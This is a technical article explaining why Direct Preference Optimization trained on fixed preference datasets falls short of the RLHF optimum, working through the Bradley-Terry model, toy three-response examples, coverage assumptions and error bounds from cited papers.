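# Offline preference optimization: why training on a fixed dataset misses the theoretical optimum

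## The exact equivalence between rewards and policies, and what it assumes

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) proposed it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure used to train the first ChatGPT. RLHF trains a separate network to score responses, then trains the language model by trial and error to write responses that score well. DPO skips both steps and trains the language model directly on a fixed dataset of judged pairs, using a loss function of the kind that trains ordinary classifiers. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the best possible outcome of the two procedures is the same model.

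This has not held in practice. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) reports that the more complicated procedure outperforms methods that train only on a fixed dataset, across comparisons by academic, industrial and open-source groups. The proof is sound, so the gap must arise because real datasets and training runs do not meet its assumptions.

### Preference pairs, rewards and two-stage RLHF

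For a given prompt $x$, a language model assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible response $y$ by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens (words or pieces of words). A model viewed this way, as a distribution over responses, is called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. A preference pair is two responses to the same prompt, one labeled chosen, $y_w$, and the other rejected, $y_l$. Developers collect comparisons instead of grades because human raters find it easier to pick one of two responses than to give accurate absolute ratings, as Dong, Xiong and colleagues point out in *RLHF Workflow* (2024).

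To get from comparisons to something a computer can maximize, most of this work relies on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley-Terry model each response has a hidden score, its reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that one response beats another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

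Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of these chances. Comparisons therefore determine rewards only up to a constant that may differ from prompt to prompt, and DPO depends on this freedom to shift rewards. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists this limit on what comparisons can determine among the basic facts of reward modelling.

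Two-stage RLHF starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a model that developers have already fine-tuned to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning). In the first stage they fit an explicit reward model $r_\phi$ to the preference pairs. It is typically a copy of the fine-tuned network with a new last layer that outputs a single number, and training minimizes the average of $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$. In the second stage the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, most often Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy to maximize

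$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

averaged over prompts. The second term is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and $\beta$ sets its price. It holds the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate, and it keeps the policy from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer.

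The penalty averages over responses from $\pi$, the policy being trained, so researchers call it the reverse KL. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Importance of Online Data* that measuring or reducing the reverse KL requires fresh samples from the current policy. The forward KL averages over the reference policy's responses, so it requires only samples collected in advance.

### From the objective to a loss on pairs

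DPO begins with a piece of algebra that earlier work had already established: the objective above has an exact solution. Fix a prompt and any reward function $r$. Moving the reward inside the logarithm turns the objective into

$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is not a probability distribution, since its values need not sum to one. Dividing it by its total, $Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, makes it one:

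$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective now equals $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. It is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescaled so the probabilities sum to one.

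Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a language model, because it sums over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues got round this by reading the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The troublesome term depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference of their rewards, so $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. Write $\rho(y)$ for $\pi^*(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$, the factor by which the optimal policy raises or lowers the probability of a response. Then

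$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_1) - \beta\log\rho(y_2)\big)$$

What remains is to put a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and fit it to the labels by maximum likelihood. Let $\rho_\theta(y)$ be the same factor for the trainable policy: its probability for a response divided by the reference policy's. The policy's implicit reward is then $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\rho_\theta(y)$, and the DPO loss is

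$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

This is the reward-model loss from the first stage of RLHF, with the implicit reward replacing the explicit one. The second stage is no longer needed, because a policy that fits the preference pairs is already optimal for the reward it implies.

Provided the reference policy gives every response some probability, any reward function can be put in this form by subtracting $\beta\log Z(x)$, which doesn't change any preferences. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that each family of rewards differing only by a shift that depends only on the prompt contains exactly one reward of this form, because a policy's probabilities must sum to one. Rewards, up to such shifts, therefore correspond one to one with policies.

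The gradient of the loss shows what a training step does:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the log probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two, the chosen response can itself become less likely. The factor $\sigma(\cdot)$ is a weight between 0 and 1. It starts at one half, when the policy equals the reference, then shrinks toward 0 for pairs that the implicit reward orders correctly by a wide margin and rises toward 1 for pairs it orders incorrectly. In the same paper, a baseline without this weight raised the probability of chosen responses and lowered that of rejected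 ones. On Reddit summarization, the resulting model degenerated into repeating the word "when".

### A world with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and let $\beta = 1$. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their true rewards are 1, 0 and 2. The reference policy therefore produces the best response, C, least often.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × $e^{r}$ | Optimal probability | Implicit reward at the optimum |
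|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.433 | −0.143 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.096 | −1.143 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.471 | 0.857 |

The fourth column sums to $Z \approx 3.137$, and dividing each entry by $Z$ gives the fifth. Each implicit reward is the true reward minus $\log Z \approx 1.143$, so the differences between rewards are unchanged. A policy that stays at the reference has an average reward of 0.9 and no penalty. A policy that always answers C has a reward of 2 and a penalty of $\log 5 \approx 1.609$, for a net value of 0.391. The optimal policy achieves the highest possible net value, $\log Z \approx 1.143$.

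Now suppose the rewards are hidden and we have only comparisons, in unlimited number, of all three pairs. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A beats B in 73.1% of them, C beats A in 73.1%, and C beats B in 88.1%. For a pair with true win rate $p$, let $q$ be the win rate that the policy's implicit rewards predict. The average loss on that pair is $-p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$, which is smallest at $q = p$. During training, labels favoring each response push the difference in implicit rewards in opposite directions. Their net effect is proportional to $p - q$, so the gradient is zero when the predicted win rate equals the true one.

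For A and B this means $\log(\pi_A/0.5) - \log(\pi_B/0.3) = 1$, so $\pi_A/\pi_B = (0.5/0.3)\,e \approx 4.53$. For C and A it means $\pi_C/\pi_A = (0.2/0.5)\,e \approx 1.087$. The comparison of C with B requires a ratio of 4.93, which the other two already imply. Only one set of probabilities has these ratios and sums to one, namely (0.433, 0.096, 0.471). DPO therefore reaches the reinforcement learning optimum without being given a reward or generating a response. If the three pairs occur equally often, the loss falls from $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ to a minimum of about 0.510, which is above zero because the labels are partly random. Changing how often each pair occurs would change this minimum but not the policy.

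### What the proof takes for granted

The example comes out exactly because it satisfies five conditions.

1. One hidden score per response explains all preferences. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, give an exact test of this. Take the log-odds of $y_1$ beating $y_2$, of $y_2$ beating $y_3$ and of $y_3$ beating $y_1$. The Bradley-Terry model holds if and only if they sum to zero for every three responses. Circular preferences fail the test, but so do many orderly ones. If A beats B and B beats C, each 73% of the time, then A has to beat C 88% of the time, and a measured rate of 75% breaks the model although nothing about the ranking is circular. A larger network cannot repair the misfit.

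2. The data cover every response. Part of this is easy: a language model's output layer never assigns a probability of exactly zero, so the reference policy gives every response some chance. The comparisons are another matter. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ different responses of 100 tokens, and a dataset holds perhaps two per prompt. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) includes a proof that the fitted preferences match the true ones everywhere only with infinite data over the whole response space. When responses are missing, the result breaks.

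3. Labels are unlimited. The argument above used the true win rate of 73.1%. A dataset that records one judgement per pair shows a rate of either 0 or 100%, and no finite gap in implicit reward reproduces that.

4. Training reaches the exact minimum. The theorem describes the bottom of the loss and is silent about the way down. As Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues note in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), no theoretical guarantee connects a given decrease in the DPO loss to an increase in expected reward.

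5. The model can represent the optimum. In the example the policy was free to take any three probabilities. A neural network reuses the same weights for all prompts and responses, and some distributions may lie out of its reach.

Song and colleagues summarize most of what the equivalence assumes as one requirement: the implicit reward must equal the true reward for every prompt and every response. They call this unrealistic because supervised learning can at best guarantee a small average error on responses like those in the training data.

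Some of these conditions apply equally to RLHF. An explicit reward model also relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption and learns from the same finite set of pairs. The claim that DPO finds the best policy for people's true rewards is therefore stronger than the claim that DPO finds the same policy as RLHF does from the same data. Swamy and colleagues proved a version of the weaker claim. They assume that the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions, that both procedures optimize exactly, and that the model can represent the policies that minimize the losses. Under these assumptions, the two procedures share the same set of optima even when the dataset is small and has poor coverage, because both minimize the same loss on the same labels and reinforcement learning only converts the fitted reward into a policy.

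Any explanation of the gap must therefore rest on a difference between the two procedures. Bad data alone can't explain it, because RLHF starts from the same data. The difference could be, for example, in how a reward model and a policy generalize to unseen responses (those in no training pair), in how well each optimization works, or in which of several equally good optima each procedure reaches.

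Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that the equivalence also requires the RLHF optimum to give the chosen response of each pair a higher probability than the rejected one. This condition does fail when the reference policy leans strongly the other way, but the algebra does not need it. If the reference probabilities in the example change to (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the rewards stay the same, the RLHF optimum becomes about (0.611, 0.112, 0.277). A is then more than twice as likely as C, although people choose C over A 73% of the time. DPO with full comparisons gives the same three probabilities, because the gap in implicit reward between C and A is still exactly 1. Yang and colleagues concede that RLHF also favours the worse response here, and regard that as the correct trade-off between reward and penalty. Their example is therefore evidence against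 the objective both methods share when $\beta$ is large and the reference policy is poor, but it does not show that the methods have different optima.

### Pairs that another model wrote

Rafailov and colleagues outline a procedure in which the reference policy generates the responses in the dataset, but they recognize that practitioners would rather reuse public datasets. If the model that produced the pairs is available, they advise using it as the reference policy. If it is not, they advise fine-tuning a model on the chosen responses alone and using that model as the reference, which "helps mitigate the distribution shift" between the unknown source of the data and the reference policy that DPO uses.

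Of the three tasks in the DPO paper, only the completion of film reviews used pairs sampled from the reference policy. That task had four completions for each of 25,000 openings, and a sentiment classifier replaced the human judge. The Reddit summaries came from a different, similarly trained model. The dialogue task used 170,000 conversations, each ending in two responses from an unidentified large model, so the paper followed its own advice and obtained a reference by fine-tuning a 2.8-billion-parameter model on the chosen responses. Fine-tuning moves the reference policy toward the data, but it adds no new responses and doesn't improve coverage of what the policy will write later in training.

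*Direct Preference Optimization* also left open how a DPO policy generalizes out of distribution, compared with learning from an explicit reward function. In an early test, models trained on Reddit posts summarized news articles, and GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to the dataset's own 36% of the time, against 26% for the PPO model. This tests unfamiliar prompts, but it does not isolate how implicit and explicit rewards rank unfamiliar responses, which is where the conditions above are weakest. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) has since studied that question and, as its title indicates, found that the implicit reward's ability to generalize is limited.

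### Offline training, online training and the uses of fresh samples

Offline training uses a dataset of pairs fixed in advance, while online training uses responses that the current policy generates during training. Lanchantin and colleagues treat the distinction as a matter of degree, measured by how many training updates they run before copying the latest weights into the model that generates responses. Copying after every update is fully online, never copying is offline, and copying every 5, 10 or 100 updates is in between. On-policy pairs come from the model being trained or, as *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) defines them, from a recent checkpoint of it. All other pairs are off-policy.

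The DPO loss does not require offline data. The most common way to bring in fresh responses is to run DPO in rounds, which is called iterated DPO.

1. Sample several responses to each of a batch of prompts from the latest policy.
2. Have a reward model, an AI judge or people compare them, and form preference pairs, for instance from the best and the worst response to each prompt.
3. Train the policy with the DPO loss on the new pairs, with or without the older ones.
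4. Make the trained policy the new source of samples and return to the first step.

Dong and colleagues, for example, ran three rounds of 20,000 prompts each. They sampled half the responses at a lower temperature than the rest, for variety, and added each round's pairs to those from earlier rounds. *PILAF* (2025) follows the same cycle of sampling, annotating and training.

Implementations differ on the reference policy. Dong and colleagues kept the original fine-tuned model throughout, while *AIPO* (2024) describes a variant that updates the reference every round. This choice changes the target policy. In the three-response world, a second round with a fixed reference would change nothing, since the policy is already optimal. With an updated reference, the second round would multiply the policy's probabilities by $e^{r}$ again and move them to about (0.248, 0.020, 0.732), the same result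 as a single round with $\beta$ halved. Some of the apparent benefit of repeated rounds can therefore come from a weaker penalty.

Because a second round changes nothing under ideal conditions, fresh samples can help only when at least one of those conditions fails. They can help in three different ways, all of which are called "online."

Sometimes a reward model trained on the old pairs labels the fresh samples, as in two-stage RLHF, so the labels add no new human judgement. Swamy and colleagues invoke the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, to argue that neither passing the preference data through a reward model nor sampling from the policy can add information about what people want, and that the first step can lose some. If these labels still improve a policy, the improvement comes from how training uses the old information. Dong and colleagues conjecture that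 a reward model usually generalizes better than a policy. Their own setup is a borderline case because they trained the reward model on a broad mixture of public preference datasets. That mixture can include judgements missing from a given policy's own pairs, though none about the new responses.

Fresh samples may instead carry new labels from people or an outside AI judge, which add information beyond the old pairs. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes an automated form called online AI feedback. At each training step, the current policy writes two responses, a separate language model picks the better one, and the DPO loss is applied to that pair. For math problems, Lanchantin and colleagues got new information from a program that checks each answer against a known solution.

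Fresh samples can be useful even without labels, because the reverse KL is an average over the policy's own responses and can be estimated without judging their quality. Song and colleagues used this to build Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO). Each update computes the ordinary DPO loss on a batch of offline pairs, then samples responses from the current policy, compares their probabilities under the policy and the reference, and adds a term that pushes the reverse KL down. Plain DPO has no such term, and it constrains the policy toward the reference only on responses in the dataset.

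Two-stage RLHF scores each fresh sample with a reward model trained on the existing preference labels, and also uses the sample to estimate the KL penalty. Offline DPO uses no fresh samples, so comparing it with PPO changes both of these at once, along with the optimizer and the form of the reward. If PPO is also given new preference labels, the amount of information differs too.

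## What the loss leaves open when responses are missing from the data

In the three-response example, DPO found the reinforcement learning optimum when the data compared all three pairs. Now suppose the data contain unlimited comparisons of A with B but none involving C, while the reference policy (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and $\beta = 1$ stay the same. Minimizing the loss still requires $\pi_A/\pi_B \approx 4.53$. But C no longer appears in the loss, so it can have any share of the probability as long as A and B divide the rest in that ratio. All of the following policies reach the minimum loss of about 0.582.

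| Policy (A, B, C) | Score for C that would produce it | Average reward if C is worth 2 | Average reward if C is worth −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.819, 0.181, 0) | −∞ | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| (0.731, 0.161, 0.108) | 0 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| (0.433, 0.096, 0.471) | 2 | 1.38 | −1.92 |
| (0.082, 0.018, 0.900) | 4.31 | 1.88 | −4.42 |

The second column gives the score an explicit reward model would have to assign to C, with A at 1 and B at 0, for reinforcement learning to produce the same policy. People would judge A against B the same way whether C was the best response or a terrible one, so the data provide no evidence for one row over another. Even if C really is worth 2, the policy in the last row has moved too far from the untrained reference policy. Its net value after subtracting the KL penalty is 0.73, below the reference policy's 0.9.

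In general, comparisons determine probability ratios only among responses connected by a chain of comparisons. A dataset with one pair per prompt determines at most one ratio per prompt and does not determine the two responses' combined probability.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) treats the DPO loss as a logistic regression. Each preference pair is a row, and each possible combination of prompt and response is a column. A row has +1 in the column for the chosen response and −1 in the column for the rejected one. There are far more columns than rows, so many policies fit equally well. In the paper's smallest example, two responses are compared twice and each is preferred once. A policy that splits evenly between them is optimal, but so is one that always gives a third response that nobody compared.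 More labels on the same pair would not remove the ambiguity.

The loss can have a minimum that training never reaches. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* points out that the loss has no explicit gradient toward high-reward responses that are absent from the pairs, and *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the missing region as a flat plateau. Suppose each response in the example has its own adjustable number, called a logit, and exponentiating the logits and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the probabilities. Each gradient step raises A's logit, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. Starting from the reference, training ends at about (0.683, 0.151, 0.166). Although C is the best response, it has become slightly less likely, and nothing has pushed its probability toward 0.9.

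A language model has no separate logit for each response, so training on A and B also changes the probabilities of other responses. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested this with a small recurrent network that made a sequence of three-way choices. They fine-tuned it on the preferred sequence from a single preference pair, then trained it on the pair. Under DPO and two related offline losses, the probabilities of both sequences in the pair fell, and the network put substantial probability on some sequences that were missing from the training data. No label favored those sequences, which gained probability because of how the network generalized.

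### When every label on a pair agrees

Unlimited comparisons at least fix the ratio of A to B. Real datasets usually have one label per pair, or a few. If the data hold a single comparison, which A won, the DPO loss is

$$\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_B/0.3}{\pi_A/0.5}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

For every $\beta$, the loss keeps falling as B becomes less likely relative to A, and it reaches zero only when B has zero probability. To bring the loss down to 0.01, A's implicit reward must exceed B's by 4.6, which means multiplying the odds of A over B by $e^{4.6/\beta}$. This factor is about 1.6 for $\beta = 10$, 100 for $\beta = 1$ and $10^{20}$ for $\beta = 0.1$. A larger $\beta$ makes it safer to stop training early, but it does not change which solutions minimize the loss. The loss also still leaves C's probability undetermined, so (1, 0, 0) and (0.1, 0, 0.9) are equally good solutions.

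Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) argued in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that this makes DPO's regularization weakest where labels are nearly deterministic. The problem can arise even when true preferences are not deterministic. If people prefer one response 80% of the time, three independent raters will still all agree 52% of the time, and the DPO optimum then gives the losing response zero probability.

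They traced the problem to the quantity that both RLHF and DPO maximize. Under the Bradley-Terry model, maximizing reward amounts to maximizing the average log-odds of winning, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which has no upper limit. On this scale, an improvement from 99% to 99.9% counts almost six times as much as one from 50% to 60%. Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), maximizes the win rate $p$ itself, which cannot exceed 1, minus the usual KL penalty. With $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty and $\rho_\theta(y)$ again for the policy's probability of a response divided by the reference policy's, the loss on a dataset of pairs is

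$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\left(\log\rho_\theta(y_w) - \log\rho_\theta(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right]$$

The DPO loss always falls when the gap between the chosen and rejected responses widens. IPO sets a target for the gap and penalizes overshooting it, so $\beta$ still limits how far the policy moves from the reference. With two responses, a uniform reference policy and people who always prefer the first response, DPO drives that response's probability to 1 for any $\beta$, while IPO stops at 0.51 for $\beta = 10$, 0.62 for $\beta = 1$ and 0.99 for $\beta = 0.1$. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also trained policies over three responses, using one comparison of each pair and labels that formed a consistent ranking. After 18,000 steps, DPO always chose the top-ranked response at every regularization strength they tried, while IPO stayed near the reference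 when the penalty was strong.

The drawback is that IPO has a different goal. In the three-response example with unlimited, evenly spread comparisons, its optimum is about (0.505, 0.247, 0.248), well short of the reward-maximizing policy. IPO also doesn't solve the problem of missing responses. An appendix to the same paper gives an example with three responses, only two of which appear in the data. IPO fixes the ratio between the probabilities of those two but leaves the third's probability undetermined, as DPO does. The paper's proof that IPO has a single optimum therefore assumes that the data, the reference policy and the trained policy all cover the same responses.

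Overconfident labels and missing responses make each other's effects worse. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) derives every DPO solution for a dataset in which no response appears in more than one pair and the policy has a free parameter for every response. A policy is optimal if it gives every rejected response zero probability and every chosen response a nonzero probability. It can therefore put nearly all its probability on text that appears in no pair. Fisch and colleagues consider this setup closer to practice than it looks, because real pairs have few labels and models have far more parameters than there are pairs. A free parameter per response is less realistic, because models share weights across responses, so training on seen responses also changes the probabilities of unseen ones, which can help or hurt.

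### What a separate reward model changes

An explicit reward model's loss has the same form, so training it on one comparison also pushes the reward gap toward infinity. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF is more robust in practice because developers regularize the reward model and it underfits the labels, which keeps its scores moderate. Because the rewards stay finite, the KL penalty can still constrain the policy. DPO has no reward-modelling stage, so it lacks this partly accidental safeguard.

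Fisch and colleagues prove a related result for a policy whose implicit reward is trained to match the score differences of a finite explicit reward. If the training pairs cover every possible response, the policy that matches those differences exactly is the RLHF optimum for that reward, which rules out the solutions that give rejected responses zero probability. The result again requires full coverage, but this is easier to approach here because the reward model can score any number of new pairs without human labels.

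Finite scores for A and B still don't determine the score for C. The reward model has to extrapolate, and the policy depends on the score it gives C. If it scores A, B and C at 1, 0 and 0, the policy is (0.731, 0.161, 0.108), from the second row of the table above. This is a cautious choice because it lowers the probability of C. Had C been worth −5, the average reward would have risen from −0.5 under the reference policy to 0.19. But C is actually worth 2, so the average reward rises only from 0.90 to 0.95, and this gain is smaller than the KL penalty of 0.11. The trained policy therefore does slightly worse than the reference policy on the objective that training was meant to maximize.

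A score of zero isn't neutral either, because comparisons determine only the gap between A and B. A reward model could equally score A at 0 and B at −1. C, at 0, would then tie with A and rise in probability to 0.247. An explicit reward model fills in what the DPO loss leaves undetermined with a particular guess, which can be good or bad.

### The theorem that RLHF solutions are a subset

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) stated as a theorem in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that the policies two-stage RLHF can produce from a given dataset are a proper subset of those that minimize the DPO loss.

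The policies that reinforcement learning can produce are a subset of DPO's solutions. This follows from the algebra behind DPO, by which the policy that reinforcement learning produces from a fitted reward has the same loss as that reward, which is the lowest possible. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that both methods therefore share a weakness, because any policy that exploits an error in the reward model is also a DPO solution.

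The proof that the subset is proper uses a DPO solution that RLHF cannot produce. The dataset has one comparison, in which $y_1$ beat $y_2$.

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A DPO solution | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The RLHF solution | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The RLHF optimum multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so a probability of zero stays zero for any finite reward. The DPO loss contains only $y_1$ and $y_2$, so the 0.9 does not affect it.

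This part of the proof requires the reference policy to give $y_3$ a probability of exactly zero. If the probability were one in a billion, a reward model that scored $y_3$ 22 points above $y_1$ would lead RLHF with $\beta = 1$ to the same 9-to-1 preference for $y_3$. Language models never assign exactly zero probability, so for real models the two sets are the same whenever the reward model can output any score. This agrees with the result of Swamy and colleagues that matching model classes have the same optima. The theorem suggests how RLHF could be safer but doesn't prove that it is. RLHF would favor an unlikely response only if the reward model gave it an extreme score, which trained networks may seldom do.

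Xu and colleagues also ran a small test in which the reference policy gave unseen responses ordinary probabilities. The test had eight prompts and eight responses, and the best response to each prompt was the one with the same number. The policy and the reward model were small neural networks, and the preference data covered only a few pairs per prompt. DPO raised the probabilities of some unseen responses above their reference values, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored some unseen responses too highly, but PPO kept their probabilities low and learned the best responses.

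PPO's explicit KL penalty, which Xu and colleagues credit for the result, cannot be the whole explanation, because at the exact optimum DPO has a built-in penalty with the same $\beta$. Under either method, a moderately inflated score is enough to double the probability of a response that starts at 0.11. The result must also depend on how large the two networks' errors were on unseen responses, or how far each optimization ran. One toy problem can't separate these explanations, but it shows that DPO can favor unseen responses even when the reference policy gives every response a nonzero probability.

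### Coverage and the two error bounds

Song and colleagues set out to prove a difference between the methods under more realistic assumptions. Earlier counterexamples, including the one with $y_3$ at 0.9, used labels that always agree, which implies infinite rewards. Song and colleagues required true rewards to be bounded. They also assumed that DPO's implicit reward has a mean squared error of at most $\varepsilon$ over responses from the reference policy.

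Their analysis relies on two definitions of coverage. Global coverage holds with constant $C_{\text{glo}}$ if, for every policy $\pi$,

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \le C_{\text{glo}}$$

Global coverage applies to every policy, including one that always gives the same response, so the reference policy must give each response a probability of at least $1/C_{\text{glo}}$. If there are three responses with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the constant must be at least 5. If there are $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, it must be at least $10^{470}$, because at least one response has a probability no higher than the average of $10^{-470}$. Local coverage places the same limit, with a constant $C_{\varepsilon_{\text{KL}}}$, only on policies whose reverse KL from the reference policy is at most $\varepsilon_{\text{KL}}$.

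Both definitions assume that the reference policy generated the response pairs. If the pairs came from another source, the denominator should use that source's probabilities instead. Coverage therefore fails when the data compare only A and B, even though the reference policy generates C a fifth of the time.

The negative result again uses three responses, with a reference policy that never produces $y_3$. Suppose the DPO policy underestimates the rewards of $y_1$ and $y_2$ by $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ each, so that its mean squared error is $\varepsilon$. It then gives each of them $e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}$ times its probability under the optimal policy. Those optimal probabilities sum to one, so the remaining $1 - e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}$ has to go to $y_3$. For an error of 0.01, $y_3$ gets 9.5% of the probability with $\beta = 1$ and 63% with $\beta = 0.1$. Because the reference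 probability of $y_3$ is zero, the reverse KL is infinite and the objective is minus infinity. Song and colleagues proved a similar result for IPO.

The infinite reverse KL overstates the practical damage. It would be infinite even if $y_3$ were the perfect answer, and it becomes finite once the reference policy gives $y_3$ any probability. If that probability is one in a million, the 9.5% share contributes about 1.1 to the reverse KL. Still, a small average error on responses in the dataset can shift a large amount of probability to responses missing from it, particularly when $\beta$ is low.

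The positive results bound how far each method falls short of the best achievable value $J(\pi^*)$, where $J$ is the true reward minus the KL penalty:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{DPO}}) = O\big(C_{\text{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big), \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{RLHF}}) = O\big(C_{\varepsilon_{\text{KL}}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)$$

Both proofs use the same argument. A trained policy is optimal for its learned reward, so its shortfall on the true objective is limited by the learned reward's error in comparing the optimal policy's responses with the trained policy's. Training controls this error only on responses from the reference policy. If a policy writes a response $C$ times as often as the reference does, that response counts $C$ times as heavily in the policy's average, so the coverage constant enters when the proofs convert errors under the reference policy into errors under the other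 two policies.

RLHF has the smaller constant because its policy cannot move arbitrarily far from the reference policy. Let the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$. The RLHF policy must do at least as well on the fitted objective as the reference policy, whose KL penalty is zero. The RLHF policy's penalty therefore cannot exceed the reward it gains, which is at most $2R'$, so its reverse KL is at most $2R'/\beta$. Local coverage within that distance is enough for the RLHF bound. This bound is never worse than the DPO bound, because the policies within any distance are a subset of all policies.

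*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) argues that global coverage is not enough for DPO when the model cannot represent the true reward. The bound above does not cover that case because it assumes a small error.

### How much depends on bounded scores

The separation between the methods depends on the limit $R'$ on learned scores. Song and colleagues concede that without it RLHF would fail on their counterexample too, because the reverse KL goes to infinity as the learned score of $y_3$ does. They defend the assumption by noting that developers routinely clip or normalize rewards during reinforcement learning, so the policy trains only on bounded scores. An implicit reward is a logarithm of a probability ratio, and there is no comparably natural way to restrict a language model so that this ratio stays bounded for every response.

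The defence describes common practice reasonably well, but the amount of protection depends heavily on the numbers. Suppose the reference policy writes some response once in a million times, and $\beta = 1$. An implicit reward could overrate that response by 100 points while adding only 0.01 to the mean squared error, and the DPO policy would then write almost nothing else. A reward model limited to scores between −5 and 5 can multiply the response's odds by at most $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which would raise its probability to about 2%.

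With $\beta = 0.1$, the same reward model could multiply the odds by $e^{100}$, which offers no protection. Song and colleagues used $\beta = 0.05$ for DPO in their summarization experiments, and at that value even scores between −1 and 1 allow a reverse KL of 40.

Bounds also do little about responses that are missing from the data but common under the reference policy. In the example with comparisons of A and B only, a reward model limited to scores between −2 and 2 could score A, B and C at −1, −2 and 2. It would fit every comparison perfectly, and the resulting policy would answer C 87% of the time. Song and colleagues show that even when the reverse KL is bounded, the probability ratio for a single response can be exponentially large, so local coverage with a small constant still has to be assumed.

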